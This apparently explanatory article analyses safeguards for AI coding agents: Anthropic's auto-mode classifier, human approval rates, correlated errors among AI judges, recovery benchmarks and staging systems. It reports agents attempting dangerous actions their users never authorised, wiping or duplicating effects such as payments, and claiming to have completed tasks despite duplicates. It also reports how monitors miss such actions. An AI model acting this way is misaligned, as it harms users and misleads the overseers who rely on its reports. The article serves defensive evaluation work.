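According to Anthropic, auto mode sorts the actions of the company's coding agent into three groups. Actions that only read or search go ahead unchecked. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead unchecked, because a user can review them and restore earlier versions. A second language model, called a classifier, allows or blocks each of the remaining actions, such as terminal commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

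The classifier first runs a fast filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower stage that reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases of overeager action, in which an agent had tried something dangerous that its user hadn't authorised.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
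|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the agent much less annoying to use but somewhat less safe. Suppose an agent attempts 990 ordinary actions and 10 dangerous ones. The second stage prevents about 80 wrongful blocks but lets about one more dangerous action through. If each wrongful block costs $1 in wasted time, the fast filter alone is better when the average dangerous action would cost more than about $77. A company could reasonably use both stages for everyday commands and the fast filter alone for commands involving its customers' data.

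Wrongly blocking an action usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. According to Anthropic's current *permission modes* documentation, a person takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the check returns no result, the action doesn't run, so an outage delays work. An overloaded human reviewer, by contrast, may start approving everything.

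The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate based on nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample is small because it includes only cases where an agent attempted something dangerous in a real session and somebody noticed. The classifier may do worse on actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A longer list of dangerous commands wouldn't fix that. Users can, however, set rules that block particular actions in every mode, whatever the classifier concludes. These rules are safer than telling the agent "don't deploy yet", which the classifier treats as a reason to block but can lose when the software condenses a long conversation.

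### Better than which reviewer?

An automatic check that misses 17% of overeager actions stops about five in six, which is a great improvement for someone who had switched off all approvals. Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully. A reviewer who missed 5%, for example, would let through less than a third as many.

Few users seem to be that careful. In Anthropic's earlier figures, they accepted 93% of prompts, but those figures couldn't show how many dangerous requests they let through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with the agent and each saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about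 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

By these figures, switching from approval by a typical user to auto mode cuts the share of dangerous commands that get through from 86% to 11%. Users would have to let the agent attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel the benefit. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, which is far less than an eightfold increase.

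The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, though, because they weren't working on their own projects and nothing they cared about was at risk. People in the earlier experiment on approval prompts refused 45% of unsafe requests, so the human catch rate depends on the setting. The classifier's 11% miss rate also doesn't replace the earlier 17%, because an obviously dangerous command is easier to judge than an overeager one that resembles ordinary work.

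Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having a model grade the damage in sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is closer to a measure of harm than anything in the tests, but users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each. The percentages also depend on what was flagged. If the systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if harm was just as common.

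Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible because the experiment compared the classifier with people clicking through routine prompts, and nobody has compared it with an expert who reviews a few important actions a day.

### Why a second check may add little

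An obvious answer to a 17% miss rate is to add another check. How much this helps depends on whether the second check catches what the first one missed. Wang and colleagues give the formula:

chance that both miss = (first check's miss rate) × (second check's miss rate on the errors that the first missed)

Suppose two automatic checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, 1% of dangerous actions get past both, or 10 out of 1,000. If the second check misses exactly the same actions as the first, 100 out of 1,000 get through, as many as with one check. Testers can't distinguish these cases by measuring each check's miss rate separately, because it is 10% in both.

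Figures from Anthropic's experiment show how much one pair of checks, an ordinary user and the classifier, would catch together. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers rejected six of those. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of the ones it missed, presumably because some commands look harmless to both. Using both checks would therefore have reduced the misses from 116 to 110. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the total would have fallen to about 100. Adding the testers helped so little mainly because they caught few commands overall, and partly because they tended to miss the same ones as the classifier.

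The errors of several AI checkers can overlap even more. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair.

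The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

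A company can let any one judge block an action instead of requiring a majority. Under that rule, the nine models would have missed only the 5.1% of cases that all of them got wrong, while a typical judge alone would have missed about a third. But at least one judge was wrong on 71% of the pairs, so an agent under such a panel might get very little done. The sentences were also deliberately ambiguous, and people often disagree about them, so these percentages don't carry over to dangerous commands.

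The overlap may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate overall, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as capability rises. This is a concern for auto mode, in which one Claude model normally checks another. But the 17% miss rate already includes this effect, because Anthropic measured it on actions its agents had actually attempted.

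Checks are more likely to fail independently when they rely on different evidence. Auto mode's classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent's reasoning can't mislead it. Wang and colleagues cite a study of automatic payment approval in which, at the same level of safety, counting independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments and counting votes blocked at least 7.4%. Technical limits are even more independent, because an access token that can't delete anything will stop a deletion even if the agent, the classifier and the user all judge it harmless.

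### What restoring a snapshot leaves behind

Undo can mean restoring the agent's own state, such as its plan, notes and workspace files, or reversing effects that have already reached other systems. If the shop's agent emails 50 customers from a faulty ledger, a snapshot from that morning restores the ledger but doesn't recall the emails.

Wang and colleagues estimate that even restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the restored agent would have repeated the fault, and in the remaining four, the error had spread to shared information that restoring one agent wouldn't correct.

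The 35 measure how often a restore could have rescued a task. They are almost no evidence of how often it could have reversed damage, because hardly any of these runs had affected anyone else's systems.

Restoring an agent to an earlier snapshot can itself cause harm. If the agent paid a supplier after the snapshot was taken, it loses its record of the payment and may pay again. Wang and colleagues cite demonstrations of such double payments in existing agent software. Banks and shops normally prevent duplicates by recognising a repeated request, but a language model writes the request again each time, and a slightly different version can look like a new request.

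### Recovery as a separate skill

An agent that does a job well may still handle an interruption badly. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared paired runs of simulated business tasks to measure this difference. One run in each pair proceeded normally. In the other, a server made the requested change but the agent never received confirmation.

In the main study, two small models completed 83.5% of normal runs. When those same successful runs were repeated with an interruption, the models recovered in only 46.7% of them, where recovering means finishing the task without omitting or repeating any effect. With the simplest recovery method, which repeats any failed request, 53% of interrupted runs produced a duplicate, such as a second charge. Two newer commercial models completed 79% of normal runs and, with the same method, recovered in 21% of interrupted runs. *Recovery-Bench*,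 which starts agents from what failed runs left behind, likewise found that models perform markedly differently in that situation than on fresh tasks.

The timing of the interruption mattered as much as the method. The table gives recovery rates for the commercial models on four tasks where Sah and colleagues could test interruptions at all three moments.

| When the fault occurred | Repeat the request | Check first, then repeat if needed |
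|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Halfway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before confirmation | 43% | 75% |

Repeating the request is safe before the change is made, because there is nothing to duplicate. When the change is half finished, a repeat conflicts with the unfinished work. In that state, checking helped on only one of the four tasks, where the agent could see what was already done and had a way to continue.

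These results are weaker evidence about the models' judgement than they seem, because the software around the model often repeated requests automatically and there were only 12 test tasks. A larger study, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), found that leading models told to do everything exactly once duplicated an action after a lost confirmation in only 0.5% of runs, provided they could look up whether the action had happened.

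But the same models duplicated actions in 56% of runs when the original request was late instead of lost. Suppose an agent requests a payment, gets no reply, and finds no payment when it checks the account. It has to send the request again if the first one was lost, but that means paying twice if the first one is only late. The two cases look identical until the late payment arrives, and Li proves that no amount of checking can tell them apart unless the agent knows the longest possible delay.

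The receiving system can easily prevent duplicates if each request carries a unique label, called an idempotency key, because it can then ignore a second request with the same key. In Li's simulation, making keys available for every action cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 28% to 4%. In a similar test by Sah and colleagues, recovery rose to 97% with no duplicates. So whether a retry does harm can depend more on the bank's software than on the agent's skill.

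Someone still has to notice the duplicates that do occur, and the agent's report is little help, because in 90% of the runs with a duplicate the agent reported that it had completed the task. Li also counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was without the money in the meantime. Neither benchmark measures how much harm these effects do, though a duplicate support ticket does less harm than a duplicate bank transfer.

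### Holding effects back

It is often easier to delay an effect than to reverse it. This is called staging, and Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that does it for a whole task:

1. The agent edits a separate copy of the files, while its messages and other outside effects wait in an outbox.
2. The system traces which information went into each change and message, and checks the whole set against the user's request, the agent's authority and company policy.
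3. If the set passes, the system applies the changes and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards them.

Checking an agent's actions together can reveal problems that no single action shows. For example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares a message for the team's chat. Each step is reasonable, but the message could expose the key.

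In tests on 45 risky tasks, Cordon stopped every forbidden effect before release, while checks modelled on existing defences did so in only 14 of the tasks. The researchers built both the tasks and the versions of the rival defences, so the result mainly shows that Cordon catches the kind of problem it was designed for. Even on similar tasks, its true miss rate could be as high as about 8% despite the perfect score.

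Staging doesn't suit every task. For example, an agent that needs a customer's reply can't continue until its message has gone out. Chen and colleagues no longer treat an effect as simply reversible once the system has released it.

Staging can even make harm more sudden. Suppose the shop's agent has 200 reminders to send, all based on a faulty ledger. If it sends 20 a day and a complaint stops it after two days, 40 customers get a wrong reminder. If the owner holds all 200 and releases them together after a check that catches such faults 75% of the time, the average is 50 wrong reminders, because one time in four all 200 go out at once. Checking the whole set and then still sending 20 a day would bring the average down to 10.

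### What happens to the jump in harm?

Automatic checks make harm rise less steeply, but they don't remove a jump. The software company's agent wipes the production database in one run in 1,000. Permission to delete the backups raised expected harm from $20 to $1,000 a run, assuming the same mistake destroys both the database and the backups. The table adds a check that misses 17% of such mistakes, and a separate copy of the data that the agent can't reach.

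| Safeguard | Expected harm per run without access to backups | With access to backups |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $1,000 |
| Automatic check | $3.40 | $170 |
| Separate copy | $20 | $20 |
| Both | $3.40 | $3.40 |

The check lowers every figure, but access to the backups still multiplies expected harm by fifty. The separate copy removes that jump because the agent can no longer destroy the last version of the data. It doesn't reduce the $20 cost of disruption while staff restore the database.

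A delay before deletion, like the 48 hours Railway now allows, postpones the jump in harm until the delay ends. That is nearly as good as removing the jump if somebody is sure to notice in time. Customers would report a missing production database within minutes, but old backups could be gone for months before anyone looked for them, so the company would need an alert as well as a delay.

A bank transfer, a disclosure of private data or an email to a customer may be impossible to undo, so the jump in harm still comes when the action is released. Staging gives a person time to review the action before then, and automatic checks can filter out most of the harmless requests. Only a small share of an agent's actions seem to be irreversible, so a company can have someone review those properly, and there is no good evidence yet that a classifier would do it as well.
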